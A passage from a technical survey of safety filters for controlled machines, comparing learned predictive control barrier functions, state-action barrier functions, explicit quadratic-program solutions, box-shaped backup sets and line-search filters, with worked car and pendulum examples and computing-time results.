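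A solver produces the training data by computing $h_{PB}$ offline for each sampled state. For a simulated car with four state variables, Didier and colleagues used almost 11 million states, including 2 million from a region slightly larger than the constraint set. The later version samples along straight lines through the state space, so the solution at one point is a good starting guess for the next.

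Online, the filter first computes the largest decrease of $\hat h$ that any input can achieve in one step,

$$\hat\delta(x) = \max_{u \in U}\big(\hat h(x) - \hat h(f(x,u))\big),$$

and then looks for the input closest to the proposal that achieves at least a fraction $\eta$ of it:

$$\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_p\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat h(f(x,u)) \le \hat h(x) - \eta\,\hat\delta(x), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1.$$

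The only unknown in each problem is the current input. For a machine with two inputs, that means two unknowns instead of the 100 in a 50-step plan.

The filter doesn't have to solve either problem in most steps. It first evaluates $\hat h(f(x,u_p))$ and applies the proposed input $u_p$ if the result is zero or less. This check takes one evaluation of the model and one of the network.

The second problem has a solution in every state, even far outside the region that the training data covered, because the input that achieves the largest decrease satisfies the constraint. (If every input raises $\hat h$, then $\eta$ has to be 1.) However, the solution is not necessarily safe, because far from the training data the network's values may be meaningless and the filter will still act on them.

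### Needless interventions inside the safe set

The exact PCBF is zero throughout the safe set, which makes it hard to approximate. If the network outputs 0.001 where the true value is 0, the filter treats a safe state as unsafe. The 2022 network could only output positive values, so the filter needed a small tolerance to accept any input without correcting it.

Didier and Zeilinger solve this by changing the training target inside the safe set. They let the slacks become negative and minimize the largest one:

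$$\bar h(x) = \min_{u_i,\,\xi_i}\; \max\{\xi_0,\dots,\xi_{N-1},\,\xi_N\}.$$

The other constraints do not change. The result measures how much room the best plan leaves at its tightest point. For the car driving towards a wall, it is $v^2/10 - d$, apart from small margins. A car at 10 m/s and 12 m from the wall gets a value of −2, so an error of 0.3 no longer makes it look unsafe. Both functions are zero on the boundary of the safe set, so they join continuously. Didier and Zeilinger prove that the combined function is still a control barrier function.

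They tested the change on an unstable linear pendulum with two state variables and a 10-step horizon. To make the errors large, they used networks with only two layers of four neurons. The table gives the total size of the corrections relative to the exact PCBF filter, over 10,000 random states with a proposed input of zero.

| Training target | $\eta$ | Inside the safe set | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
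| PCBF | 1 | 9.33 | 1.05 |
| Extended PCBF | 1 | 3.50 | 1.10 |
| PCBF | 0.2 | 1.92 | 0.41 |
| Extended PCBF | 0.2 | 1.35 | 0.48 |

The network trained on the extended function had a higher mean squared error than the other network, 0.25 against 0.11, but led to fewer needless corrections, presumably because its errors changed the sign less often. Lowering $\eta$ helped even more. With $\eta = 1$, the only acceptable input is the one that lowers $\hat h$ most, so every false alarm causes the largest possible correction. Outside the safe set, however, the filter brings the machine back more slowly when $\eta$ is below 1.

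Even with a perfect network, the filter can brake harder than necessary under this rule. Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the controller requests full acceleration. The next state would have a value of +0.05, so the proposal fails the check. Full braking keeps the value at −2 and no input lowers it, so $\hat\delta$ is zero. The constraint becomes $\hat h(f(x,u)) \le -2$, which only full braking satisfies, whatever $\eta$ is. An acceleration of 4.8 m/s² would have been safe. Didier and Zeilinger define an input as safe inside the set if the next value is at most zero. The filter could avoid the unnecessary braking by using that limit whenever some input can meet it.

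### What the stability theorem gives up

The theorem assumes that $|\hat h(x) - h_{PB}(x)| \le \epsilon_h$ throughout a larger region around the safe set, and that the state cannot leave this region. Let $\delta(x)$ be the decrease that the exact PCBF guarantees and $w$ the disturbance. Didier and Zeilinger show that

$$h_{PB}(x^+) \le h_{PB}(x) - \eta\,\delta(x) + 4\epsilon_h + \sigma(\|w\|),$$

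where $\sigma$ grows from zero with the size of the disturbance. The factor of four arises because the filter uses the network twice. It can misjudge both the present and the next value by $\epsilon_h$ when it computes the largest available decrease, and again when it enforces that decrease.

Far from the safe set, $\eta\,\delta(x)$ can exceed the error terms, and the state then moves towards the set. Close to the set, $\delta(x)$ shrinks towards zero and the error terms can exceed $\eta\,\delta(x)$, so the theorem gives only ISS.

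Hard invariance is lost, because the theorem guarantees that a machine starting in the safe set stays there only if the network has no error and there is no disturbance. Didier and colleagues suggest larger constraint margins as a partial remedy, but the designer then has to know how far the state can stray, which depends on $\epsilon_h$.

In the linear example, the theorem guarantees very little near the safe set. A better network with three layers of 16 neurons had a mean squared error of 0.006, or a typical error of about 0.08. The largest error must be at least that large, so $4\epsilon_h$ is at least 0.3. The planning margins increased by only 0.001 per step, and the guaranteed decrease near the safe set can be equally small. The simulated pendulum nevertheless converged to its constraints, probably because a smooth network makes almost the same error in neighbouring states. These errors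 mostly cancel when the filter subtracts one value from the other, but in the proof they have to be added.

In the 2022 simulations, a car that started outside its lane returned to it when the network was well trained, but no longer converged to the constraints when the network was poorly trained.

### Computing times for two simulated cars

On the 2022 car, the exact PCBF filter took 176.5 ms per step on average, with a standard deviation of 197 ms. The approximate versions averaged between 3.0 and 5.3 ms, with standard deviations of at most 1.5 ms. The approximation brought the average below the 50 ms sampling period and made the filter's timing much more predictable.

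Didier and colleagues report a 58-fold reduction in average computation time for a variant that requires a fixed rate of decrease and solves only one problem, which may have no solution. The variant that always has a solution was 34 to 39 times faster than the exact filter, depending on the size of the network.

The later paper has a harder example, a miniature race car with five state variables, two inputs and nine obstacles. The driving controller aimed for the opposite side of the area at 3 m/s and ignored the obstacles. From five starting positions, the filter steered and braked the car around every obstacle for 70 steps. The filter took 0.26 ms on average to accept a safe proposal and 37 ms to correct an unsafe one. The exact filter took 500 ms, so the learned filter was about 1,900 times faster for safe proposals and 13 times faster for unsafe ones.

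The sampling period was 20 ms. If the filter has to correct one proposal in ten, its average time is about 4 ms, but each correction takes almost two sampling periods. As implemented, the filter is therefore late whenever the car needs a correction. A PSF can follow its stored plan when an answer is late, but this filter has no stored plan. A solver built for such small problems might be fast enough, since the search covers only two numbers.

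The offline computation is also substantial. Computing 12 million training values took 20 hours on 48 processor cores, computing another 6 million for validation took 16 hours, and training took 2.2 hours. Didier and Zeilinger trained the network on the cube root of the target, which magnifies differences near the boundary of the safe set, where accuracy matters most. Like an HJ value function, the network is valid for only one arrangement of obstacles.

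### A certificate for the state and input together

The slow part of the race car's filter is the non-convex search for an input. To avoid it, He and colleagues learn the barrier's value at the next state directly, as a single function $Q(x,u)$ called a state-action control barrier function (SACBF).

A function $Q$ is an SACBF for a set $S$ of states that satisfy the constraints if two conditions hold for every $x$ in $S$. Some input in $U$ must give $Q(x,u) \le 0$, and every input that does so must lead to a next state in $S$. If $B$ is an ordinary barrier function, then $Q(x,u) = B(f(x,u))$ meets both conditions. The filter solves

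$$\min_{u \in U}\|u - u_p\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(x,u) \le 0,$$

and no longer needs the model online.

The designer can now choose how $Q$ depends on the input. He and colleagues use

$$Q_\theta(x,u) = q_1(x) + q_2(x)\,u + u^\top Q_3(x)\,u,$$

where three neural networks supply the coefficients and $Q_3$ is positive semidefinite, so the function never curves downwards in $u$. The networks can be as complicated as necessary in $x$. Once the filter has measured the state, the coefficients are just numbers, and the problem is convex with one quadratic constraint.

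The car fits this form exactly. With $B = v^2/10 - d$ and an acceleration $a$ over one step of 0.1 s,

$$Q = \underbrace{\tfrac{v^2}{10} + 0.1v - d}_{q_1} + \underbrace{(0.02v + 0.005)}_{q_2}\,a + \underbrace{0.001}_{Q_3}\,a^2.$$

At 12 m and 10 m/s this is $-1 + 0.205a + 0.001a^2$, which is zero at about 4.8 m/s², the limit found earlier. With a single input, the permitted values form an interval, and the filter can find its ends with the quadratic formula, without a solver.

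A convex quadratic cannot exactly represent the safe inputs of a robot passing an obstacle, because those inputs do not form a convex set. It must either rule out passing on one side or misjudge some inputs. He et al. show that a suitable quadratic exists for control-affine systems that a linear controller can stabilize near an equilibrium, but its safe set may be small. A suitable quadratic may not exist for other systems.

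The training target resembles the PCBF. Let $c(x) \le 0$ describe the constraints and let $B_0$ be a known barrier function with a small safe set. Then, in its simplest form,

$$B_N(x) = \min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \max\Big\{\max_{0 \le i < N}\big(c(x_i) + \lambda_i\big),\; B_0(x_N)\Big\},$$

with margins $\lambda_i \ge 0$. Because the plan ends in a valid barrier function, $B_N$ is valid for every horizon, and a longer horizon does not shrink its safe set. He (2026), in *Learning-based control under constraints*, a doctoral dissertation, points out that this target takes the worst value along the plan, whereas the PCBF adds up the violations. As a result, $B_N$ can be negative inside the safe set from the start, which is what the extension of the PCBF achieves afterwards.

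### How an error in the certificate becomes a violation

Suppose the network's error is at most $\Delta$ for every relevant state and input, so that $|Q_\theta(x,u) - Q(x,u)| \le \Delta$. The conclusions that follow from this bound depend on the margins in the training target.

| Margins in the target | Filter's constraint | Condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_i = 0$ | $Q_\theta \le 0$ | The filter's problem has a solution at every step | The violation is at most $\Delta$ |
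| $\lambda_i = \lambda$ | $Q_\theta \le 0$ | $\Delta \le \lambda$, and the problem has a solution at every step | No violation |
| $\lambda_i = i\lambda$, contractive $B_0$ | $Q_\theta \le -\lambda + \Delta$ | $\Delta \le \lambda/2$ | A solution at every step and no violation |

Suppose the car's network has no margin and its values are 0.2 m too low everywhere. The filter then accepts a state 9.8 m from the limit at 10 m/s, although the car needs 10 m to stop. The filter commands full braking from there, but the car still overruns a painted stop line by 0.2 m or hits a wall at 1.4 m/s.

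Training with a limit 0.2 m in front of the wall removes the overrun, but the filter's problem can still have no solution if the error varies. Suppose the network's values are 0.2 m too low at 10 m/s and correct at 9.5 m/s. The filter lets the car reach 9.8 m at 10 m/s, then brakes fully for one step. The network now correctly gives a positive value for every input, so the filter's problem has no solution, and the proof does not cover what happens next.

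A contractive safe set rules this out. From every state in such a set, some input not only keeps the machine inside but also brings the value down to $-\lambda$ or lower:

$$\min_{u \in U} B(f(x,u)) \le -\lambda \quad \text{for every } x \in S.$$

The network's estimate of this input's value is at most $\Delta$ too high, so the input satisfies $Q_\theta \le -\lambda + \Delta$ and the filter's problem has a solution. Any other solution has a true value of at most $-\lambda + 2\Delta$. If $\Delta \le \lambda/2$, this bound is at most zero, so the next state is in the safe set and the same argument applies there.

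Contraction is a strong requirement. The car's largest safe set is not contractive, because on its boundary full braking only just preserves the spare distance. If the car cannot reverse, no safe set that contains a standing car is contractive, because a car standing as close to the wall as the set allows can only stay there or move closer. Even with a reverse gear, a large $\lambda$ may be hard to achieve. An error of 0.2 m requires $\lambda = 0.4$ m, so a single step of 0.1 s must be able to improve the certificate by 0.4 m from anywhere on the boundary. With the smaller set $d \ge v^2/6$, one step of full braking gains 0.65 m at 10 m/s but only 0.05 m at 1 m/s.

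The margin also grows along the plan, so a long horizon can use up the available room. Model error reduces that room further. If the real next state can differ from the predicted one by $\kappa$, and $B$ changes by at most $L_B$ per unit of state, the condition becomes $\lambda \ge 2\Delta + L_B\kappa$. For example, brakes that deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of 5 leave the car 0.05 m/s too fast after one step. At 10 m/s this adds about 0.1 m to its stopping distance, and $\lambda$ has to grow to cover it.

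### The pendulum test

He and colleagues tested the SACBF on a simulated inverted pendulum between elastic walls, with two state variables, one torque input and a time step of 50 ms. They sampled a grid of 64,000 combinations of state and torque, solved a 7-step planning problem from the next state each combination produced, and trained the SACBF on the roughly 40,000 samples with moderate values. The tests started from 551 random states near the edge of the safe set and ran for 50 steps. A network that imitated a predictive controller proposed the inputs.

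Without a filter, 63.52% of the runs were safe. The table shows the share of safe runs and the average computing time per step with each SACBF.

| Margin | Quadratic in the input | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.05%, 1.0 ms | 65.15%, 2.5 ms |
| Tightened constraints | 98.73%, 1.0 ms | 82.40%, 2.7 ms |
| Contractive set | 100%, 0.9 ms | 96.91%, 2.1 ms |

The quadratic version with a contractive set also kept 100% of runs safe with two other controllers, which were safe in 37% and 57% of runs on their own. Full MPC with a 7-step horizon was just as safe but took 38.5 ms.

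Most of the improvement comes from the margins. An ordinary learned barrier function without a margin left the safety rate unchanged at 63.52%, and the quadratic SACBF without one raised it by less than seven percentage points. The experiment shows the saving in time, but it does not show how much safety the new form adds by itself, because He and colleagues did not test an ordinary barrier function with a contractive set.

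The unrestricted network can represent the certificate more accurately, but it did worse in all three rows. He et al. attribute the violations that occurred with the contractive set mainly to suboptimal solutions. The optimization problem is non-convex in the input, and they solved it with fmincon, a general-purpose MATLAB solver that may stop at a local solution.

As with a PSF, a suboptimal input is still safe if it satisfies the constraint, so in the 17 failed runs either the solver must have returned an input that broke the constraint or the network's error must have exceeded $\lambda/2$. Evaluating the network for a few hundred torques between −4 and 4 would have shown which. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a convex problem makes the filter more reliable, but weak evidence that a simpler network is a better certificate.

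### Can anyone bound the network's error?

Both theorems need a bound on the error that holds everywhere in a region. Such a bound always exists, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded region has a largest value, but the error may still be too large. He and colleagues mention two ways to estimate it.

One way to bound the error is to measure it on a grid and limit how much it can change between grid points. Checking the car's certificate every 0.1 m, 0.1 m/s and 0.5 m/s², for distances up to 30 m and speeds up to 10 m/s, takes about 640,000 points. Between a grid point and the middle of a neighbouring cell, the exact certificate can change by 0.21 m at high speed. An equally steep network could change by as much in the opposite direction, so the provable bound is 0.43 m plus the largest error on the grid. Proving $\Delta \le 0.2$ m would take about ten times as many points,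 even if the network had no error at any of them. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of states, as on an HJ grid, and also with the number of inputs.

The other way is statistical. By the $3/n$ rule, 64,000 random samples without an error above $\Delta$ would show with 95% confidence that at most about 0.005% of the sampled region has such an error. But the theorem requires the bound to hold for every state and input. The filter also searches for inputs with a low network value instead of choosing them at random, so it favours inputs whose value the network underestimates.

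Values that are too low are dangerous, while values that are too high only make the filter more restrictive or leave it without a solution. Didier and Zeilinger suggest a training loss that pushes the network above the true function, though they considered their race car network accurate enough without it. The training values can also be wrong, because the offline solver may find only a local optimum for a nonlinear system. Comparing the network with those same values will not reveal the error. To reduce this risk, He and colleagues recommend solving each problem from several starting points.

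Neither set of experiments established the bound that its theorem requires. The pendulum's contractive set had $\lambda = 0.05$, so the proof needs $\Delta \le 0.025$, but the case study does not report $\Delta$. The 100% is therefore an experimental result, and 551 safe runs are still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.5% for starting states of this kind. For the linear pendulum, Didier and Zeilinger estimated statistically, with 99.999% confidence, that the state has a more than 99.75% probability of staying in the region where they had collected training data. This supports one assumption of the stability theorem, but it does not rule out exceptions or measure $\epsilon_h$.

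### Feasibility everywhere or invariance with small errors

Didier and Zeilinger object that the SACBF needs samples over both states and inputs, instead of states alone, and that its optimization problem is guaranteed to have a solution only if the approximation error is small. They also object that its theory does not cover the machine's return to the safe set after a disturbance pushes it out.

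He and colleagues consider the extra sampling a minor drawback. This is plausible for the quadratic form, because a quadratic in two inputs has only six coefficients, which six well-chosen inputs per state determine. For the race car, that would still mean solving 72 million planning problems instead of 12 million, which would take about five days instead of 20 hours. A designer could first fit a network to $B$ and use it to compute the training values for $Q$, which would save most of this time but add a second approximation error.

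They object to earlier learned barrier functions, including the approximate PCBF, because approximation errors can destroy the invariance of the safe set and the online problem is hard to solve. The SACBF is clearly better on the second point, as long as a convex set describes the machine's allowed inputs well. Whether the safe set stays invariant despite approximation errors depends more on the margin than on the form of the certificate. The proof for contractive sets uses only the difference between the network and $B(f(x,u))$, so it would work equally well for a network that approximates $B$ alone, if the solver reliably found an input that satisfied the constraint.

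The SACBF filter could also return an input in every state. If no input satisfies its constraint, it can apply the input that minimizes $Q_\theta$. Finding that input is again a convex problem and always has a solution. He and colleagues suggest relaxing the constraint in such cases, but they do not prove that the machine then returns to the safe set.

An SACBF filter needs no model online, so researchers can also try to learn the certificate without one. In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) learn it from recorded transitions. Their method keeps a safety guarantee when a known safe controller guides the learning and the error is bounded, but the version that uses reinforcement learning alone has no formal guarantee.

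## Filters with no online solver or a known number of steps, 2022 to 2026

The learned filter for the miniature race car was fast on average but took almost two sampling periods whenever it had to correct the car. That delay is unacceptable in a motor drive or a flight computer, where every evaluation has to finish on time. Several groups have therefore replaced the solver with a stored formula, a simple check or an algorithm with a known number of steps. Most of their filters need a linear or piecewise linear model.

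### Why the slowest evaluation matters

If a command is late, the machine runs without feedback until it arrives. *EIQP* (2025), which presents a solver for quadratic programs, therefore requires a certified algorithm to finish within the sampling period, either by returning a solution of guaranteed accuracy or by reporting that none exists.

Most developers rely on measurements instead. According to *A direct optimization algorithm for input-constrained MPC* (2023), they typically run thousands of closed-loop experiments and analyse the recorded times statistically. These tests cannot rule out frequent late answers on a fast machine. If 10,000 independent evaluations all finish on time, the 95% upper bound on the rate of late answers is about 0.03%. A motor drive with a period of 150 µs runs its filter 6,667 times a second, so this bound allows about two late answers per second.

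Nearly all solvers let the user cap the number of iterations. This limits the run time, but a solver that stops at the cap may return an input that violates the safety constraint. A certificate has to show that the solver always finishes before reaching the cap.

*A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (Arnström and Axehill, 2020) gives an offline algorithm that computes the exact worst-case number of iterations for active-set solvers. These solvers start with a guess of which constraints hold with equality and revise it until it is correct. The algorithm finds every sequence of guesses that the solver can go through for the states of interest. In theory, the worst-case number of iterations can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns, but *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control*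 (2023) notes that solvers are often far from this limit in practice.

Wu, Che and colleagues (2025), in *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP*, give a solver whose iteration count grows only with $\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ unknowns, whatever the data. It is five times faster than their earlier certified solver. It accepts only separate upper and lower limits on each unknown, whereas a barrier condition usually links several inputs.

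### Solving the quadratic program in advance

With a single barrier constraint and no input limits, the filter's QP has a closed-form solution. Mestres and colleagues extend this to any number of constraints $b_i^\top u + r_i \ge 0$. At the solution, some constraints are active, meaning that they hold with equality. If $B$ collects the vectors $b_i$ of the active constraints as columns and $r$ their constants, the solution is

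$$\lambda = -(B^\top B)^{-1}(B^\top u_p + r), \qquad u = u_p + B\lambda.$$

A guess about the active constraints is correct if no entry of $\lambda$ is negative and $u$ satisfies all the other constraints. The state space therefore splits into regions, each with its own formula. The result requires the QP to have a solution at every state and the active vectors $b_i$ to be linearly independent.

The formula is easy to evaluate, but finding the right region can take a long time. With $m$ inputs, at most $m$ constraints can be active, so $p$ constraints give up to $\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{p}{k}$ combinations. That is 56 for 10 constraints and 2 inputs, but 21,700 for 20 constraints and 5 inputs. Mestres and colleagues found that, on random problems, checking every combination was faster than a standard solver when there were many inputs and few constraints, and slower when there were few inputs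 and many constraints.

Testing the region from the previous step first reduces the average time. In a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, the filter had to search for a new region only 8 times in 3,000 steps. The worst-case time does not improve, because a failed test adds to the time of a full search. The filter used slack variables to ensure that a solution always existed, so it penalized violations of the roll and yaw limits instead of ruling them out. The aircraft stayed within its limits in the simulation.

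If the machine and its barriers are linear, the designer can do most of this work offline. The regions then have flat sides, and the designer can store the formula for each one.

### Turning a safe set into a barrier

Wabersich and colleagues use such a stored table in their motor filter, but they first need a barrier function. They start from a convex control invariant set $\Omega$ for a linear machine, with the origin in its interior, and scale this set up or down about the origin. The barrier depends on the smallest scaled copy that contains the state:

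$$\gamma_\Omega(x) = \min\{\gamma \ge 0 : x \in \gamma\Omega\}, \qquad h(x) = 1 - \gamma_\Omega(x).$$

At the origin $h = 1$, on the boundary of $\Omega$ it is zero, and outside it is negative.

The proof that $h$ is a valid barrier relies on linearity. A state $x$ that is 80% of the way to the boundary equals $0.8z$ for some $z$ on the boundary. Since $\Omega$ is control invariant, some allowed input $u$ takes $z$ to a state $Az+Bu$ in $\Omega$. The input $0.8u$ then takes $x$ to $0.8(Az+Bu)$, which lies in $0.8\,\Omega$, so $h$ does not fall. This input is allowed because the set $U$ is convex and contains zero.

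The filter only has to limit how fast $h$ falls. It requires $h(x^+) \ge (1-s)\,h(x)$, where the designer chooses $s$ between 0 and 1. Writing this condition directly would put one optimization problem inside another, since $h$ is itself the result of a minimization. Wabersich and colleagues avoid this by making the next scaling factor $\gamma^+$ an extra unknown:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{u \in U,\; \gamma^+ \ge 0}\;& \|u-u_p\|^2 \\
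\text{subject to}\;\;& Ax+Bu \in \gamma^+\Omega, \quad \gamma^+ \le 1-(1-s)\,h(x).
\end{aligned}$$

If $\Omega$ is a polytope (a set with flat sides) given by $Hx \le \mathbf{1}$, the first constraint becomes $H(Ax+Bu) \le \gamma^+\mathbf{1}$. If the input limits are also linear, the problem is a QP.

The parameter $s$ sets how early the filter intervenes. If the current state is 80% of the way to the boundary, $s=1$ allows the next state to lie on the boundary, as an ordinary invariance check would, while $s=0.2$ allows it to be at most 84% of the way. Smaller values make corrections earlier and smoother but leave the controller less freedom.

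The set can also be defined implicitly, as all the states from which a predictive filter has a valid plan. Scaling every constraint on the plan by $\gamma^+$ then scales the set. This gives the predictive filter the same tuning parameter, but the filter still has to solve a planning problem at every step.

### Recovery within a reserve

The filter can also bring back a state that has left $\Omega$ if the designer builds $\Omega$ from a larger set $\tilde\Omega$. Some input must be able to keep the state in $\tilde\Omega$ even under an invented disturbance from a set $W$. The designer then sets $\Omega = \nu\tilde\Omega$, with $\nu < 1$ chosen so that $\Omega$ contains every state that would stay in $\tilde\Omega$ whichever disturbance in $W$ occurs.

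From any state in $\tilde\Omega$, some input leads to a state in $\Omega$ that could withstand the invented disturbance. Since the disturbance is not real, the machine can always return to $\Omega$ in one step, so the filter's milder requirement also has a solution. Outside $\Omega$, where $h$ is negative, the condition $h(x^+) \ge (1-s)h(x)$ shrinks the excess, $-h$, by at least a fraction $s$ per step. With $s=0.3$, less than 3% of it remains after ten steps.

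This guarantee covers fewer situations than the recovery theorem for PCBFs. The set $\tilde\Omega$ lies inside the constraint set, so the guarantee applies to a machine that has used up part of its safety reserve but not to one that has violated a constraint. The reserve also takes up much of $\tilde\Omega$ in high dimensions. With ten state variables and $\nu=0.9$, the working set has only about 35% of the volume of $\tilde\Omega$.

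Wabersich and colleagues tested recovery on the ten-state pendulum chain, where $\tilde\Omega$ was the zonotope that had taken about a second to compute. When the chain started outside $\Omega$ and the proposed inputs were random, it consistently returned to the safe set. The QP had 55 unknowns besides $\gamma^+$ and took 3.4 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 ms. These times come from a general solver, so they do not give a worst-case bound.

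### A stored table on a real motor

Each evaluation of the motor filter takes at most 28.04 µs of the 150 µs sampling period, which leaves the rest for measuring the motor's two currents and setting its two voltages. The stored table has 127 regions, and the filter finds the right one from the two currents, the two proposed voltages and $h$.

Wabersich and colleagues also varied $s$ on the running motor. Lower values produced earlier and smoother interventions, as the theory predicts.

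The test did not cover the recovery theorem, because the motor's own current controller kept the state inside $\Omega$. The linear model describes the motor at a constant 1,000 revolutions per minute. Because the equations for the currents depend on speed, a filter for a wider speed range would need more tables or a safety margin.

### When a neural network replaces the exact barrier

Wabersich and colleagues propose learning $\gamma_\Omega$ with a neural network for machines that cannot solve the exact quadratic program fast enough. This weakens the guarantee from hard invariance to input-to-state stability. They tested the network on a simulated car with six states, which had to stay within 0.3 m of its path at 30 km/h. The learned filter reduced the time per step by 8%, from 5.95 ms for the exact filter, which planned 80 steps ahead, to 5.47 ms. That reduction is too small to justify the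 weaker guarantee.

The learned filter was slow because it searched for a safe steering command by trying 128 values at every step, though each trial took only about 0.04 ms. With batched evaluation on parallel hardware, a single query to the network was 128 times faster than an exact barrier evaluation. The network saves time when a computer needs many barrier values at once, as in training with thousands of parallel simulations. Its timing is also more predictable because every query requires the same operations.

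Wabersich and colleagues suggest the learned filter for embedded processors without a solver, but this network seems too large for that. It has two layers of 2,048 neurons and so about 4.2 million weights. Trying 128 commands takes roughly 540 million multiplications, which must finish within 50 ms. With two inputs, a grid of the same density would have 16,384 points. A much smaller network might fit, though probably with a larger error.

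### A box to return to

Leeman, Köhler and colleagues avoid the QP in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022). They use system level synthesis, a design method that directly optimizes a machine's response to disturbances instead of its controller gains, which makes the design problem convex for linear systems. They compute a simple safe set and a backup controller together by solving one linear program offline.

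The safe set is a box that the machine may leave temporarily. The linear program finds the largest box from which the backup controller keeps the machine within all constraints for $N$ steps and has it back in the box after step $N$, for any disturbances within a known bound.

This condition allows much simpler shapes than invariance does. For a car that can also reverse, one example is a box of distances from the wall between 10 and 20 m and speeds up to 5 m/s in either direction. A car at 10 m driving towards the wall at 5 m/s has to leave the box, because it needs 2.5 m to stop. If it keeps accelerating away from the wall at 5 m/s², it stops at 7.5 m after one second and is back at 10 m after two. The box is therefore not control invariant, but a backup controller can return the car to it after 20 steps.

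Online, the filter predicts the next state under the proposed input. If that state lies in the box for every possible disturbance and the input is within its limits, the filter applies the input. Otherwise it applies the next step of the backup controller. The check takes a few comparisons per state variable.

The guarantee is as strong as that of a robust predictive filter. A machine that starts in the box never violates a constraint, provided the linear model and the disturbance bound are correct. However, the filter is more restrictive because it replaces an unsafe input with the backup input instead of the nearest safe one, and because a box often fits the largest safe set poorly.

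Leeman and colleagues compared three filters on a simulated mass with two states and a 10-step horizon. The explicit filter took 0.031 ms, an ordinary robust predictive filter took 4.8 ms, and a filter that optimized the backup controller online took 65.7 ms. The slowest filter had a nearly maximal safe set. The explicit filter's box covered some states that the ordinary filter could not certify.

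### Searching along a line

A piecewise affine model uses a different linear formula in each region of the state space. Engineers use such models for machines that switch between modes and to approximate machines with nonlinear dynamics. The safe set is then often a union of many shapes, so finding the nearest safe input requires a mixed-integer program that both selects a shape and computes the input.

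He, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and safe learning-based control of piecewise affine systems*, search along a single line instead. Their filter needs a control invariant set $S$, made of polyhedra and ellipsoids, and a policy $\pi_s$ that keeps the state in $S$. It considers only inputs between the safe one and the proposal,

$$u = \pi_s(x) + \lambda\,(u_p - \pi_s(x)), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

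and takes the largest $\lambda$ for which the input is allowed and the next state lies in $S$.

Each flat side of a polyhedron gives a linear inequality in $\lambda$, and each ellipsoid gives a quadratic one. The filter can therefore compute $\lambda$ with divisions, square roots, minima and maxima. If the proposal is safe, $\lambda = 1$ and the filter leaves it unchanged.

The search handles nonconvex safe sets, but it may miss a small correction that lies off the line between the safe policy's input and the controller's. For example, if the safe policy passes an obstacle on the left and the controller proposes to pass slightly too close on the right, the line runs through the obstacle, so the filter sends the machine to the left.

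In the experiment, a simulated car with two states and one steering input followed a model with nine regions. He and colleagues learned $S$ from 10,000 sampled states and also trained a network as the safe policy. Without a filter, a controller that imitated MPC was safe in 19.53% of runs. The table gives the average computing time per step and the share of safe runs with this controller for three learned sets.

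| Shapes in the learned set | Line search | Mixed-integer program | General nonlinear solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ellipsoids | 0.21 ms, 100% | 84.5 ms, 100% | 8.6 ms, 100% |
| 15 polyhedra, 15 ellipsoids | 0.34 ms, 100% | 64.7 ms, 100% | 8.7 ms, 96.88% |
| 5 polyhedra, 5 ellipsoids | 0.18 ms, 97.66% | 44.2 ms, 97.66% | 8.5 ms, 90.62% |

The line search was about 190 to 400 times faster than the mixed-integer program and just as safe. With ten shapes, both methods failed equally often, so the learned set is a more likely cause of the failures than the search. The safety proof assumes that $S$ is invariant under the safe policy, the model is exact and no disturbances act. He and colleagues acknowledge that their learning method does not guarantee this invariance.

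### A line search for predictive filters

*Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (He, Alan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to backup CBFs, which simulate a backup policy and calculate how the current input would change the simulated trajectory. This calculation uses derivatives, which may not exist at a corner of the constraint set or when the trajectory moves along the border between two regions. The paper's exact filter therefore enforces the barrier condition for every derivative that occurs arbitrarily close to such a point. In a simulation that started at a corner of the constraints, a pendulum violated a limit within the first 0.05 seconds under a filter that used only one of these derivatives, but not under the exact filter.

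If the model's regions depend on the input as well as the state, the exact filter must solve a mixed-integer program. The backup input always satisfies this program's constraints, so a line search from that input towards the proposal always finds a valid answer.

He and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated building with four rooms and two heaters. The filter had to keep the heated rooms below 26 °C while the controller tried to bring the other two to 20 °C. The line search was one to two orders of magnitude faster on average and controlled the temperatures almost as well. It stayed slightly further from the limit, as expected from a more restrictive filter.

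The approximate filter keeps the invariance guarantee if its output is locally Lipschitz, meaning that it does not change too abruptly with the state. The theorem assumes this property without proving it. Even the exact mixed-integer solution can jump as the state changes, so the assumption may fail in the cases where the faster method is most useful.

The amount of computation also varies with the state. Each time the backup run travels along a border between regions, the filter may have to consider the derivatives of several neighbouring regions. In the worst case, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of times this happens. To limit this growth, He and colleagues suggest a shorter horizon or a different backup policy.

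### One barrier and many actuators

For a filter with a single barrier constraint, the difficulty lies in the actuator limits. An aircraft may have several control surfaces that can all contribute to a correction, but each can move only so far. The filter has to solve

$$\min_u \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(u_i-u_{p,i})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^\top u \ge b, \quad u_{\min,i} \le u_i \le u_{\max,i},$$

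where the weights $w_i > 0$ express how costly it is to change each input.

The filter in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* tests whether this problem has a solution by setting each input to whichever of its two limits adds more to $a^\top u$. If the total is below $b$, the actuators cannot satisfy the constraint. Otherwise, one number $\lambda \ge 0$ determines all the inputs. Each input moves from its proposed value in proportion to $\lambda a_i/w_i$ until it reaches a limit. The total $a^\top u$ is piecewise linear in $\lambda$ and never decreases as $\lambda$ grows. The solution is given by the smallest $\lambda$ at which $a^\top u$ is at least $b$.

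For example, suppose three actuators with equal weights have proposed inputs of zero and limits of 1, 2 and 4, and together they must supply 6 units. The chain bends where each actuator reaches its limit, at $\lambda = 1$, 2 and 4, where the total is 3, 5 and 7. The total reaches 6 on the last segment, at $\lambda=3$, where the inputs are 1, 2 and 3.

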